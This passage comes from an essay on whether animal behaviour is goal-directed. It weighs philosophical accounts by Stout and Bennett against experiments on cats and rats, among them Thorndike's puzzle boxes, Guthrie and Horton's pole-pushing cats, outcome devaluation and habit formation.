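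He prevents this by limiting which beliefs and desires we may attribute to an animal. Its beliefs must relate systematically to what reaches its senses. Its basic desires must stay much the same over time unless something observable explains a change, as when an animal that wanted food an hour ago has since gorged itself. Together, the beliefs and desires must fit what the animal does on many occasions.

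The belief that pushing at the left wall brings food is reasonable by these standards, at least at first, whereas a belief that food comes from touching the ceiling would have no basis in the rat's experience. But the rat also senses the result of each push, so the belief becomes harder to attribute with each push that brings no food.

### Can facts explain mistaken actions after all?

Stout (1991), in *The Teleological Explanation of Action*, rejects the idea that we always explain actions at the most basic level by beliefs. One of his examples is "I watered the plant so that it would not die in the drought." Philosophers who follow Donald Davidson treat this as resting on a more immediate explanation, that the speaker wanted the plant to live and believed that watering would keep it alive. Stout sets out what he considers the best argument on their side:

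1. When an agent acts on false beliefs, her reasons for acting are those beliefs and not facts outside her.
2. The same explanation by her beliefs works just as well when the beliefs are true.
3. So at the basic level her reasons are the same in both cases.
4. So facts outside her are not part of the most basic explanation, even when her beliefs are true.

Stout accepts steps 1 and 2 but denies that step 3 follows. On one reading, the argument assumes that if beliefs explain an action completely, no explanation that cites outside facts can be equally basic. But Stout thinks an event can have two complete explanations. Suppose somebody releases gas in a room, and about 20 seconds later a sensor on the far side registers its tenth molecule. We can explain this by diffusion, which depends on factors such as air pressure and temperature, or by the velocities and positions of the ten molecules.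 According to Stout, both processes are real and lead to the same reading.

I think this is a fair reply for successful actions. But a mistaken action still needs an explanation, and there is no relevant fact to explain it.

Stout answers that we attribute a false belief to an agent when other facts explain what she does, by a method of reasoning that works as if the belief were true. Perhaps the layout of the box and the position of the tray explain the repeater's behaviour if we work out what it should do as though the lever were still on the left. If so, Stout can say that the repeater believes the lever is still there. His account therefore still requires the mistaken agent to take something to be so, as Ducasse's does, though Stout analyses belief in terms of purposive behaviour and Ducasse analyses purposive behaviour in terms of belief.

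Another of Stout's examples shows how little the agent needs to know about the mechanism. He posts a letter so that a Mr X will get it, and the postal service delivers it. Whatever leads him to post it doesn't need to contain a model of the postal service, but it does need to be sensitive to whether posting will work. If Mr X has no postal address, Stout will do something else, such as giving the letter to someone to take round. This is knowledge of when an action works, like the postman's knowledge about the doorbell and power cuts. Ducasse doesn't require even this, since on his account a man who thought that posting a letter always works could still post one in order to reach Mr X.

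Stout requires a good deal of this sensitivity before he attributes a purpose. He imagines a Blob that turns up in a garden, crawls over the grass and learns to swim when someone drops it into a pool. He doesn't yet attribute a purpose to it. The Blob then heads for a bowl of milk, but the owner of the garden keeps moving the bowl away. It goes to a patch of bamboo, breaks off a stem and jabs the owner in the shins until it can reach the milk. By then, Stout thinks, the Blob has a strategy and therefore a purpose. It doesn't need to understand how milk nourishes it, but it must change its methods when they fail, which the repeater has not yet done.

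Butterfill, in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, suggests that there are at least two kinds of purposive action. Some philosophers explain actions by facts and others by mental states. On his view, each model fits some cases but neither fits them all, so the two sides are not really disagreeing about the same thing. If he is right, a rat's press might be purposive in a way that involves no belief. That wouldn't show that the rat acts because of an outcome it wants, which is the kind of purpose the sceptic says it lacks.

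### When one inner process covers every case

A thermostat set to 68 degrees closes its switch when its temperature falls to 66 and opens it at 70. We could say that it wants the room warmer and thinks that closing the switch will make it so. Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, considers this way of talking instructive but false, because a single physical process explains everything it was supposed to explain. Bennett calls such a process a mechanism, meaning something inside the system that turns an input into an output, not the steps by which an action produces its outcome.

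His condition for a genuine goal is that some class of the system's behaviour falls under one explanation of the form "it did this because it thought this was the way to get G", but not under any one generalisation that links a single sensory kind of input, such as a certain smell, to a single kind of movement. "Evidence that food is near" is not a sensory kind, because a smell, a sound and a footprint can all be evidence of food while having nothing else in common.

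Bennett describes a chameleon that flicks out its tongue and catches a fly. The chameleon seems to want the fly and to think that this is how to get it. But suppose we find that one fairly simple process controls the whole performance, in which the fly's nearness sets off the tongue and the fly's position fixes the direction. Bennett expects thoughtful people to respond, "Oh, so that's all it was!" and to stop explaining the behaviour by wants and thoughts. He treats the condition as a matter of degree, so the case for a goal is strong if thousands of different processes lie behind one pattern of behaviour and so-so if only a handful do.

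Following Taylor, Bennett gives priority to the simpler, physical explanation because physical explanations are more basic and apply more widely. An explanation by goals therefore has to offer something they don't. It can group together the things an animal does to escape from predators, which may have nothing in common physically. Bennett compares an observer who knows what the animal thinks and wants with a physiologist whose knowledge of its brain is good but not perfect. The observer may be able to predict that the animal will do something to improve its chances of escape, without knowing whether it will climb or lie still. The physiologist can predict that it will make roughly climbing-like movements towards a tree, but not whether it will hold on tightly enough to get away.

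Any situation in which a goal requires an action also has a physical description, so it seems that we could always link the action to that description and ignore the goal. The physiologist Denis Noble raised a similar objection to Taylor in *Analysis* in 1967, and Taylor replied in the same volume. Bennett's condition provides an answer, because a long list of physical descriptions that share nothing except the action they require is not a single rival explanation. D. H. Mellor also criticized Taylor's book, accusing him of two fallacies in *Mind* in 1968. Holborow (1970), in *Mellor's Mistakes about Taylor's The Explanation of Behaviour*, replied that Mellor was the one who was mistaken.

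Davidson objected that Bennett's condition implied that an animal could lose its beliefs and desires when scientists discovered a single process behind its behaviour. Bennett replies that the condition depends on whether there is a single process, not on whether anyone knows about it. Christopher Peacocke objected that a creature with only one way of catching flies could still catch them intentionally. Bennett answers that this depends on what triggers the movement. If one kind of stimulus always produces one kind of movement, he sees no strong reason to think that the creature is guided by thoughts. If the creature makes the same movement in response to many different clues that a fly is near, it meets his condition.

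A rat that presses whenever it sees a lever seems to fail this standard, and Bennett says it makes no difference whether such a pattern is innate or learned. But the vending machine customer would seem to fail it too if we considered only her presses, since she sees the button and pushes it. We are confident that she wants chocolate because she also gets it from shops, friends and the back of the cupboard, and no single process is likely to account for all of that. So lever presses alone can't settle whether the rat meets Bennett's condition. We would have to look at the other things it does to get food and ask whether its pressing belongs with them.

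An animal's behaviours can all result in food without being explained by the goal of food. Bennett imagines a man, Joe, who hates about forty cities, each for a different reason. All of them happen to have the same system of local government. "Joe hates cities with that system" is true of the cities he knows, but it explains none of his hatreds. Similarly, an animal might contain many separate processes that each happened to lead to food. To explain its behaviour by the goal of food, we need some reason why it has processes *that lead to food*. Bennett suggests two possible reasons. Evolution may have kept the processes because they got food for the animal's ancestors, or the animal may be able to learn new ways of getting it. In the case of a rat that presses a lever for food, the explanation would have to depend on learning, because none of its ancestors ever met a lever.

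Bennett also describes an animal that can't learn at all. It picks up many kinds of information about how to get what it wants and acts on them in many ways, but it never drops a method that has stopped working. He bets that no such animals exist, and says that a modest number of changes to their surroundings would kill them. But he thinks that if evolution had given them their methods because those methods got results, we could still explain their behaviour by their goals. On his account, then, persisting with a failed method does not by itself show that an animal has no goals.

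## Persistence after the apparatus is changed

The repeater, the rat that keeps pushing at the left wall, is invented, but real animals have behaved in nearly the same way. Their behaviour helps the sceptic less than one might expect, mostly because an animal might persist for several reasons and few of the experiments can distinguish between them.

### Thorndike's altered boxes

*Animal Intelligence* (Thorndike, 1911) includes puzzle-box experiments first published in 1898. In box A, a cat could release the bolt on the door by clawing or biting a wire loop at the front. In box B, the loop was at the back, where a cat was less likely to hit it by accident. Even so, three cats that already knew box A learned box B faster than other cats had learned box A. The loops also looked different, since the one in A was thin wire wrapped in bluish thread and the one in B was coated in black rubber and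 three times the diameter.

Thorndike took a dog that had escaped 26 times from a box with a loop at the front and put it in a box with the loop at the back. Two dogs without its experience never got out of the second box. This dog took 7 minutes on its first trial, 35 seconds on its second, 2 minutes 5 seconds on its third and 5 seconds by its tenth. Thorndike then raised the loop by six inches, and the dog got out in 20 seconds. Nine days later he replaced the loop with a small wooden platform, which resembled it only in position, and the dog got out in 10 seconds.

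Thorndike argued that the dog did not know which object opened the door, though he expected readers to think it did. He thought the animal never picked out the loop as a particular thing, so it couldn't notice that the platform resembled the loop in one way and differed in others. In his view, the dog reacted to a vague overall situation, and almost any part of that situation could set off the movement.

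His evidence was that the animals also reacted when there was no point. Cats clawed at a loop or button when the door was already open. After a loop was removed, they pawed at the place where it had been, just as the repeater does, although Thorndike gives this only one sentence and doesn't count the pawings. He had also taught cats to climb the front of their cage for fish when he called "I must feed those cats", and they climbed just as readily when he told them his name.

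However, the cats could learn to tell such things apart. Thorndike took a cat that was just learning to climb at his call and began mixing in another sentence, "I will not feed them", after which he gave it nothing. The cat took 60 trials to learn to climb every time it heard the call, and 380 trials with the other sentence to stop climbing at that. It responded to both at first because it wasn't attending to the difference, and it began to attend when the difference decided whether it got fish. A cat that paws at a missing loop may likewise have paid little attention to the loop, which is a different failing from not knowing how a loop can open a door.

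Thorndike relied more on how slowly cats' escape times fell than on their persistence when he denied that they understood their boxes. A cat that saw how a catch worked should do the right thing at once from then on, so its time should drop suddenly and stay low. He allowed that a sudden, lasting drop might also happen without insight if the act was very simple, but he never saw one with complicated acts.

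In one box, a cat had to press down a thumb latch and push the door outwards in the same scramble. Thorndike tried eight cats in it. All of them pressed the latch at some point, but only five escaped. Three of the five learned to go straight for the latch. The other two escaped several times and then stopped escaping, which Thorndike thought impossible for an animal that had once worked out what to do.

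The cats' slow learning is good evidence that they hadn't worked out the latch. It is much weaker evidence for Thorndike's other claim, that a cat never does something because it realises that doing so brings food. He compares the cats to people learning to swim, juggle or play tennis. A tennis player improves slowly and often can't say which change in her swing made the difference, but she is trying to get the ball over the net the whole time. Thorndike says the comparison holds only if we leave out everything else in the player's mind, which would include her purpose. So slow improvement doesn't show that either the player or the cat lacks a purpose.

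Thorndike tested the claim more directly in another experiment. He put six cats into a box repeatedly, and each time they pulled a loop, came out and ate fish. He made three walk in through the door, and after 18, 26 and 37 trials they began going in by themselves. He dropped the other three in through a hole in the top. They had the same chance to connect being in the box with getting fish, but after 50, 60 and 75 trials none had gone in by itself. Thorndike concluded that the thought of being in the box couldn't make a cat go in, and that the cat must already have made the movement of going in.

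Thorndike had usually dropped one very small kitten into the box. After about 80 trials, it would finish its fish, go up into the doorway, whirl round, rush out again and search for more. Thorndike described this as going out without going in, and took it as further evidence that the kitten had connected fish with a movement, not with an idea of the box. But the kitten did search for fish when it came out, and it had eaten fish after coming through that doorway dozens of times. It may have believed that coming through the doorway brought the fish. If so, it was still acting to get fish, though it was wrong about what brought it.

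Thorndike thought animals probably had some such expectations. In the experiment with the call, the cats already habitually climbed when they saw him coming. He called, waited ten seconds, and then got up to fetch the fish. After 30 to 60 trials, some cats climbed before he had moved. He thought the call probably reminded them of what he was about to do, though he admitted it might have become linked directly to climbing. He concluded that animals probably do have ideas of absent things, but use them only in a few narrow practical matters.

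### The cats and the pole

Edwin Guthrie and George Horton, of the University of Washington, gave cats a simpler task. In their film *Cats in a puzzle box* (1938), a cat in a box with a transparent wall opens the door by pressing against an upright pole, and finds food outside. Each cat dropped most of its needless movements and ended up pushing the pole in its own fixed way. Their 1946 book on the experiments includes drawings, made from film frames, of the cats at the moment the door was released. Lewis (2021), in *Learning Movements by Association without Reinforcement*, describes each cat's poses as strikingly similar from trial to trial but quite different from those of other cats.

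Guthrie explained this even more simply than Thorndike had explained his own results. He held that an animal returning to a situation does what it last did there. In his view, reward doesn't strengthen anything, and escape matters only because it takes the cat out of the box before another movement can replace its last one. If Guthrie was right, the cat pushes the pole because it pushed it last time, and the food plays no part.

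At one point in the film, Guthrie and Horton changed the pole. Cinema Cats' *Cats in a Puzzle Box (1946)*, a film fan's description of the footage, says that a cat that had already learned to rub the pole kept opening the door afterward. This is a weak test, because the cat may have been responding to whatever pole it found, like the follower with its lever. The writer's impression that the cat seemed more aware of what the pole did is also very weak evidence.

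On the same cat's forty-first trial, somebody had left the entrance door open. The cat tried to leave that way, failed, and then sat and meowed. It was still inside when the film cut off after about 1 minute 23 seconds. On the next trial it got out in just over 20 seconds. Guthrie could say that the open door had changed the situation, so that the sight of the box no longer set off the usual push. A cat that wanted to get out would also try an open door, but it is harder to explain why such a cat didn't go back to the pole when the door proved useless.

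Maier (1964), in *Principles of Animal Psychology*, classes Guthrie's method among those that leave no opportunity for insight. If the apparatus gives a cat no chance to see why pushing the pole opens the door, its failure to do so is weak evidence about what it could understand elsewhere.

Lewis tested Guthrie's theory with a computer model. A model cat moves around a grid of 20 by 20 squares, one of which lets it out. At each square it stores the last move it made from there, and it repeats this move whenever it comes back. The model has no reward or goal. The cat nearly always got stuck in a loop and never escaped. Lewis then added a 5 per cent chance of making a random move instead of the stored one, and the cats began to escape. Across 50 model cats, the median escape took about 19,000 moves on the first trial and about 250 on the twentieth.

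So an animal's escape times can fall steeply even if it has no goal, and an observer who saw only the times might think Lewis's cats had learned how to get out. The loops raise a problem for the opposing view, because an animal that only repeated itself would be in serious trouble, so real animals must have some way to stop.

But the model did not reproduce the fixed endings that had impressed Guthrie and Horton. In runs of 30 trials, the last five moves before an escape had typically occurred on about 13 earlier trials, compared with 17 for a stretch of five moves ending 40 moves before the escape. Lewis also found a gap in Guthrie's reasoning, because escape takes the cat out of the box only until the next trial, when it can replace its last movement with another.

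Moore and Stuttard suggested a different source for the fixed movements in 1979. They found that cats rub against a pole when a person is present, whether or not the rubbing gets them anything. Cats commonly greet by rubbing. *Cats and owners interact more with each other after a longer duration* describes kittens rubbing their heads against their mothers and adult cats rubbing against each other. *Effects of Human Presence and Voice on the Behaviour of Shelter Dogs* found that shelter cats rubbed and scratched their enclosure doors only when a person was there. Guthrie and Horton's cats may have been greeting the people watching them by rubbing against the nearest object, the pole.

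In *An Experimental Study of Rod-Touching Behavior in Cats*, Imada, Tsukahara and Imada (1987) put four cats in a cage with a thin upright rod. One cat often rubbed its head or flank on the rod when an observer was present, but not when she was absent. A second played with the rod using its paws, but mostly rubbed against the netting at the front. The other two sat still in a back corner. When the observer changed position in a second experiment, the first two cats moved to stay as close to her as they could, while the other two took little notice. Imada and colleagues concluded that pressing the pole is an innate response to a person and depends on how attached the cat is to that person.

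This is a strong conclusion to draw from four cats, only one of which did quite what the theory predicts. But it fits Moore and Stuttard's finding and the behaviour of the shelter cats, and it explains why a cat might push a pole without any thought of the door. It doesn't show that opening the door had no effect on Guthrie and Horton's cats. One could test this by letting some cats open the door by rubbing and opening it for others at the same moments, whatever they were doing. If both groups came to rub the pole equally often, the door and the food would be irrelevant. Greeting also doesn't explain the clawing at wire loops that Thorndike saw, because cats don't greet people that way.

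### Animals that cope with the change

Some animals still succeed after a change that should make a fixed routine fail. Von Glasersfeld mentions rats that swim to the food when someone floods their maze. These rats can't simply be replaying the leg movements they learned on foot.

But the rats could be replaying something other than movements. Lewis's model cat stores directions, such as "east from here", rather than leg movements, and an animal can go east by walking or swimming. If a flooded maze still looks enough like the dry one, a rat with a habit of turning left at one corner and right at the next would reach the food without having it in mind. The flooded maze therefore rules out only habits in which a situation triggers particular muscle movements.

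Thorndike had found that cats learned nothing from watching each other. One of his cats certainly saw another pull a loop 8 times, and probably saw it 18 more times, but still didn't learn to do it. In 1992, however, Heyes and colleagues reported an experiment that seemed to show that rats could learn from watching. A rat watched from behind wire mesh while another rat pushed a hanging joystick 50 times, always to the left or always to the right, and got food for it. When the watcher had its turn, it got food for pushing in either direction, but it tended to push the way it had seen.

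The experimenters also moved the joystick to an adjacent wall after the demonstration. It now swung at right angles to its old path, so a rat couldn't push it both towards the same part of the box and to the same side of its own body. The rats pushed it to the same side of the body as their demonstrators had. They seemed to have learned an action by watching it, and to have carried it over to the joystick's new position.

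Mitchell and colleagues then turned the joystick round by 180 degrees between the demonstration and the test, and the rats pushed it the opposite way from their demonstrators. A rat that pushes the joystick left mostly touches the right side of it, and apparently leaves a smell there. The next rat sniffs that side and pushes the joystick left too. Turning the joystick round moves the smell to the other side, so the next rat pushes it right.

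Campbell and Heyes (2002), in *Rats smell*, separated the effects of smell and sight. Each demonstrator moved a lever either up or down for food, and an aluminium screen hid half the demonstrators from the observer rats. On the test, all the groups mostly pressed down. Among the rats whose view was blocked, those whose demonstrator had lifted the lever made a larger share of upward movements than those whose demonstrator had pressed it. Among the rats with a clear view, the difference was too small to be reliable.

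In a second experiment, each rat watched a demonstrator move a lever in one direction, then went into a different box where another rat had been moving the lever in the opposite direction. The observer tended to move the lever in the same direction as the other rat, which it had never seen.

Smell probably isn't the only reason the rats pushed the joystick in the same direction as the demonstrator they had watched. In another of Heyes's experiments, observers matched the demonstrator's direction only if a tone and food had followed its pushes, which a smell on the joystick doesn't easily explain. But a smell could have moved with the joystick to its new wall, so the rats' success there no longer shows that they had learned an action by watching. More generally, an animal tested on a moved apparatus may be responding to something that moved with it.

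Experimenters can also leave the apparatus as it was and change its surroundings. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes training rats in one set of Skinner boxes and testing them in another set elsewhere in the laboratory that looks, smells and feels different. The lever works the same way in both. Yet animals sometimes perform a learned action less in new surroundings, and *Changes in the Influence of Alcohol-Paired Stimuli on Alcohol Seeking* takes this to suggest that the surroundings partly support the action.

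An animal that thought only "pressing a lever brings food" should press as much in the new box as in the old one. Pressing fell instead, as we would expect if the old surroundings helped to trigger a habit. But a rat might also press less because it is exploring the strange box, or because it does not assume that a lever works there as it did in the old one. A person in an unfamiliar building may likewise hesitate over a button that she would press without thinking in her own office.

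New surroundings can also bring an action back. When pressing a lever no longer brings food, a rat gradually stops pressing it, which psychologists call extinction. Bouton's experiments suggest that the rat retains what it originally learned but has also learned not to press in those surroundings. A rat that has stopped pressing in one box may start again in another, even though the lever there brings no food either. An observer who saw the rat only in the second box might conclude that it had never noticed that pressing had stopped working.

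Bouton also thinks that habits are less permanent than they seem and that goal-directed action can return, and he finds that the work on changed surroundings fits this view. If he is right, moving a lever could change what we are trying to measure, because a rat that pressed out of habit in the old arrangement might start pressing for the food when something about the box is new.

### Four explanations of persistence

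Lloyd Morgan kept ducklings that drank from a tin and washed in it. When the tin was empty, they went on trying to drink and wash for some minutes. Perhaps they believed it still held water, or perhaps they hadn't noticed that the water was gone. They may instead have had a habit triggered by the sight of the tin, or ducklings may make these movements at any such object without learning to. The same four explanations could apply to a subject that repeats an action after the apparatus is changed, and they lead us to expect different behavior next.

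If the animal mistakenly believes that its action still works, each failure is evidence against that belief, so it should give up and, if it still wants the outcome, try something else. It should also act in other ways as though the outcome were coming. A rat that believes its push has brought food should look in the tray, just as the kitten that rushed out of Thorndike's box looked for fish.

How soon a rat should stop pressing a lever that no longer delivers food depends on how often pressing was rewarded before. A rat that got a pellet for every press has good reason to stop after a few failures, but one that got a pellet for only one press in fifty has often pressed dozens of times for nothing and been right to continue. We therefore can't infer much from the number of useless presses until we know how the experimenter trained the animal.

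Factors other than understanding also affect how long an animal persists. In *Home Sweet Home* (2023), pet cats received food puzzles that they could solve and then one that they couldn't. During the impossible puzzle, they spent 46 per cent of the time handling the apparatus and 37 per cent on unrelated activities. Cats that lived indoors handled it for more than twice as long as cats that roamed outside, with medians of 32.8 and 14.8. The indoor cats may just have had less practice at finding other things to do, so the difference gives little reason to think they understood the puzzle less well.

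A habit should depend more on the situation than on the result. It should weaken when the surroundings change, even if the apparatus still works, and persist for a while in familiar surroundings after the apparatus stops working. It should also continue when the animal no longer wants the outcome, which psychologists test by outcome devaluation.

If the response is innate, untrained animals should make it too, and it should need a trigger but no reward. Nobody fed the cat in Imada and colleagues' first experiment for rubbing the rod, and it stopped rubbing when the observer was absent. Moving the rod should make little difference to such a cat, which would rub the rod in its new place or something else near the observer.

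Innate tendencies may also affect how long an animal persists with a learned action. Thorndike sometimes kept the door shut after a cat had licked itself, and the cat didn't lick again straight away, whereas a cat that pressed a thumb latch without success would press it again. Thorndike admitted that he didn't know why. Perhaps trapped cats are naturally inclined to keep clawing at things but not to keep licking themselves. If so, persistence partly depends on which action the experimenter chose to reward.

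If an animal persists because it hasn't noticed the change, it should stop when it does notice, and making the change more obvious should prevent the mistake. Failure to notice explains how the mistake begins, but not what kind of behaviour it is, since a rat that hasn't noticed that the lever is gone could be acting on a belief about the lever or out of habit. It also doesn't explain a long run of mistakes well, because a duckling with its bill against dry metal has had ample opportunity to find out that there is no water.

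Several of these explanations can be true of the same animal. Thorndike describes sheep that had to jump a hurdle as they boarded a ship. Someone took the hurdle away, and the next five or six sheep jumped anyway. He suggests that sheep may have an instinct to jump where they see another sheep jump, or that following the flock over walls and brooks has made it a habit. They may also have been watching the sheep in front rather than the ground. None of this shows whether the sheep had any purpose in boarding, or whether a sheep that jumps an actual hurdle knows what the jump is for.

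Persistence shows that some change made no immediate difference to what the animal did. If the repeater pushes at the bare left wall, its push doesn't depend on seeing a lever there. It may still know how the mechanism works, because an electrician who forgets that she has moved her lamp will also reach for the old place. Nor can we infer that it has no purpose, because a rat with a mistaken belief about where to push would do the same.

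Hundreds of useless pushes would be strong evidence against a purpose if every press had produced food during training and the rat never checked the tray between pushes. The story of the moved lever omits how the rat was trained and what else it did between pushes, so the sceptic cannot tell whether either condition held.

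## Knowledge that an action brings its outcome

To find out whether a rat presses a lever for food, an experimenter can change how much it wants the food or whether pressing brings it. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, defend a rule along these lines that they had proposed in 1990. On their rule, we should explain an animal's action by its beliefs and desires only if experiments show that two conditions hold:

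1. The action depends on a belief that it causes the outcome.
2. The action depends on a desire for that outcome.

*GOALIATH*, a later theory of goal-directed behaviour, calls these the belief criterion and the desire criterion. They are close to Ducasse's test for purpose, which requires a belief and a desire to cause the act together, but Heyes and Dickinson add a way to check them in an animal that can't tell us what it thinks. Neither condition requires the rat to know about the wire between the lever and the food dispenser.

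### Making the food unwanted

Outcome devaluation changes how much the animal wants the outcome and leaves the apparatus alone. Adams and Dickinson reported its effect on lever pressing in 1981. As Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe it, the experiment had three stages:

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets.
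2. The experimenters gave the rats pellets to eat and injections of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. In one group the illness followed the pellets. The other group had both the pellets and the illness, but at separate times. After several rounds, rats in the first group were eating fewer pellets than rats in the second.
3. The rats went back to the lever, which now delivered nothing. Rats in the first group pressed it less than rats in the second.

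The absence of pellets in the last stage matters because they would have spoiled the test. If a press had produced a pellet that now disgusted the rat, the rat might have pressed less afterwards because pressing had just had a bad result. Thorndike could explain that without supposing that the rat had food in mind. Without pellets, no press had that result. Both groups also found that pressing no longer produced pellets, so that can't explain why one group pressed less. The rats that pressed less seem to have combined two things they had learned separately, that pressing brings these pellets and that these pellets are nasty.

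A later experiment shows that a test with food can mislead. In *Stimulus control of habits* (2023), some rats developed an aversion to sucrose pellets after lithium injections, while others received harmless injections of salt water and kept eating the pellets. When the lever delivered no pellets, the two groups pressed equally often. When it delivered pellets again, the rats with the aversion pressed less. A researcher who ran only the second test might have concluded that these rats had been pressing for food all along.

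How often an animal presses is also weak evidence by itself of whether it is pressing for the food. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1* (2013) includes a lithium test on rats that had received various drugs during training. Rats with an aversion to the food pressed much less than rats without one. The drug eticlopride made rats press more overall, but the experimenters found no reliable change in how much the aversion reduced their pressing. So a rat can press a lot and still be pressing for the food.

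A sceptic could say that the lever itself put off the rats in Adams and Dickinson's first group, because it reminded them of the pellets. Robert Rescorla's experiments of the 1990s make the simplest form of this explanation less likely. He trained hungry rats to press a lever and pull a chain, with one action earning pellets and the other sugar water, and then paired one of these foods with illness. In a test with neither food, the rats did less of whichever action had earned the food paired with illness, so they weren't simply put off the whole box. But the lever and the chain are different objects, and each might remind the rat of its own food. A pole that a rat pushes left for pellets and right for sugar water would be a better test, since the rat sees the same pole before either movement.

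### The rat may not know that it has gone off the food

A diner who was ill the night after eating oysters may order them again and discover only when the plate arrives that she can't face them. Something similar seems to happen to rats. Balleine and Dickinson let thirsty rats press for sugar water in a single session and then made them ill, either immediately or after a delay. In a test without sugar water, the rats pressed less only if they had tasted it again after the illness. If the illness had taught them that sugar water is a warning of sickness, one pairing should have been enough to reduce their pressing. Balleine and Dickinson use the term "incentive learning" for finding out what an outcome is now worth by consuming it.

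Incentive learning makes it risky to infer a habit from persistence. A rat that keeps pressing after sugar has been paired once with illness may still want the sugar because it has not yet found it unpleasant. Heyes and Dickinson give a similar example, in which rats that press for sugar water while hungry are then made thirsty instead. Dickinson and Dawson found that this shift changed what rats did only if they had previously had sugar water and food pellets while thirsty. Unchanged pressing after the shift would therefore not show that the pressing had never depended on a desire.

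Rescorla's rats don't fit this pattern, because they changed their behaviour after one pairing without tasting the food again. Balleine and colleagues think the difference depends on how near an action is to the reward. In their earlier experiments, rats pressed the lever and then pushed a panel to reach the food tray. An aversion to the food reduced panel pushing immediately, whether or not the rats had tasted the food again, but it reduced lever pressing only if they had. Rescorla's box had no panel, so pressing the lever or pulling the chain was closer to the food.

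To test this, they trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order. Half had to press a lever and then pull a chain, and the other half did the reverse. The rats learned the order, since they were most likely to perform the second action within two seconds of the first. They then had one session with sugar water, in which they performed each action about six times a minute. Eight rats received lithium immediately afterwards, and the other eight received it six hours later, too late to connect the illness with the sugar.

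The next day, the rats had access to the lever and chain for 30 minutes but got no reward. Those that had been ill straight after the sugar performed the second action less than the others, but both groups performed the first action about equally often. In another experiment, all the rats were given lithium immediately after the sugar, and half then tasted the sugar again. Tasting it again reduced the first action but had no effect on the second.

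Balleine and colleagues conclude that two processes affect what the animal does. Near the food, signals of food attract or repel the animal directly. Further away, the animal acts on what it has found the food to be worth. If they are right, the earlier action is better evidence of purpose than the action nearest the food, even though a rat thrusting its head towards a food tray looks purposeful. This is because a change in the attraction of the food doesn't alter the earlier action until the rat has found out what the food is now worth.

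### When pressing stops making a difference

Contingency degradation tests the other condition by changing what pressing achieves, while the animal wants the food as much as before. Suppose that whenever a rat presses, it has a 5 per cent chance of a pellet in that second, and that no pellets come in seconds when it doesn't press. We can measure how much difference pressing makes by subtracting one probability from the other:

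ΔP = P(food | press) − P(food | no press)

At first, ΔP is 0.05 − 0 = 0.05. The experimenter then adds free pellets, so that a second without a press also has a 5 per cent chance of producing one, and ΔP falls to 0.05 − 0.05 = 0. A press is still followed by a pellet as often as before, so if each pellet simply strengthened the press before it, the rat should keep pressing. But a rat that presses to get more food has no reason to continue, because it would now get just as much by sitting still.

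The free pellets change only what happens when the rat doesn't press the lever. The circuit from the lever to the dispenser works as it did before, and the rat can learn about the change from experience without knowing that the circuit exists.

An experimenter can go further and make pressing prevent food, so that ΔP is negative. *The three principles of action* gives this as an example of the test and predicts that goal-directed pressing will stop while habitual pressing continues.

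But free food also fills the animal up and keeps it busy at the tray. One precaution is to train a rat to perform two actions, each for a different food, and then give only one of the foods free. If the rat mainly gives up the action that earned that food, a full stomach can't be the whole explanation, though the experimenter should still check that the rat hasn't just grown tired of that food.

The test also takes time, because the rat has to experience the new arrangement to learn about it. If its pressing falls gradually, the rat may be learning what pressing now does, or a habit may be fading. Outcome devaluation largely avoids this problem, because the rat doesn't press for food again between training and the test.

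### What practice does to the same movement

In *Actions and Habits* (1985), Dickinson reported that devaluing the food reduced a simple food-rewarded activity in rats after limited training but not after extended training. A rat might start out pressing a lever to get food and end up pressing it out of habit, though the behavior looked the same throughout.

Dickinson thought that a rat's pressing becomes a habit because the rat stops experiencing how its rate of pressing affects the food it gets, not because it has pressed many times. A rat that is still learning presses quickly at some times and slowly or not at all at others, and it gets more food when it presses more. Once well trained, it presses and gets food steadily, so it no longer finds out what would happen if it stopped. If this explanation is right, a rat should form a habit even after brief training, provided that food depends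 only weakly on how fast it presses. Dickinson found that such an arrangement did favour habits.

The arrangement is easy to produce. If the lever delivers food only for the first press after each minute or so, a rat that presses twice as fast gets hardly any more food, whereas it gets about twice as much if every press has the same chance of producing food.

Rats trained in the second way can stay sensitive to devaluation for a long time. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* (2022) used a schedule on which about one press in three produced alcohol. After 50 sessions, and again after at least 100, rats pressed the alcohol lever less when they had just had alcohol than when they had just had sugar water. Dickinson's explanation predicts this result, but the result supports it only weakly, because the experimenters didn't compare these rats with others on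 a schedule that tied reward less closely to pressing. Some rats also became more sensitive to devaluation over time, while others became less sensitive.

Some apparent habits may also have come from too little incentive learning. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* (1995), hungry rats learned to press for pellets, and some then ate the pellets when they weren't hungry. After moderate training, these rats pressed less than hungry rats when they were later tested without hunger and with no pellets delivered. In rats trained for longer, the experimenters found a reliable effect of this experience only after giving them more opportunity to eat the pellets while not hungry. So the well-trained rats' pressing still depended partly on what the food was worth to them.

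The effect of extended training has been much harder to demonstrate in people. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues published the best-known positive result in 2009. Participants pressed keys for M&Ms and Fritos while patterned images on a screen showed which food was available. Some trained for one day and others for three. They then ate one of the foods until they had had enough. In the test that followed, the one-day group pressed less for that food, but the three-day group kept pressing.

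Sanne de Wit and colleagues, in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), reported five failed attempts to produce habits by training people longer, including attempts to replicate Tricomi's result. Groups led by Eva Pool and Rani Gera also found that extra training made no difference. However, most participants in both studies didn't respond less for the food they had eaten, even after only one day of training, and the researchers suggested that the task creates habits very quickly.

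Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suggest instead, in *The evaluation of devaluation*, that many of these participants still wanted the food. They knew they wouldn't have to eat it during the test, and they could have been saving it for later. Some may have stopped eating early because they were embarrassed or wanted to go home. Someone who keeps pressing for M&Ms because she wants some for the bus is acting for a purpose.

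To make the devaluation more reliable, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the food with money and then changed one of the rewards into a loss. Their main analysis covered 107 students, 55 trained for one day and 52 for three. The extra training had no effect, and most students stopped responding for the reward that now cost them money. Those who kept responding were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions about the change. The researchers' prediction of a single pattern of behaviour was partly wrong, because they found two. But when they reanalysed the data from Pool's and Gera's studies, they again found that people's behaviour looked more habitual when the devaluation had worked less well.

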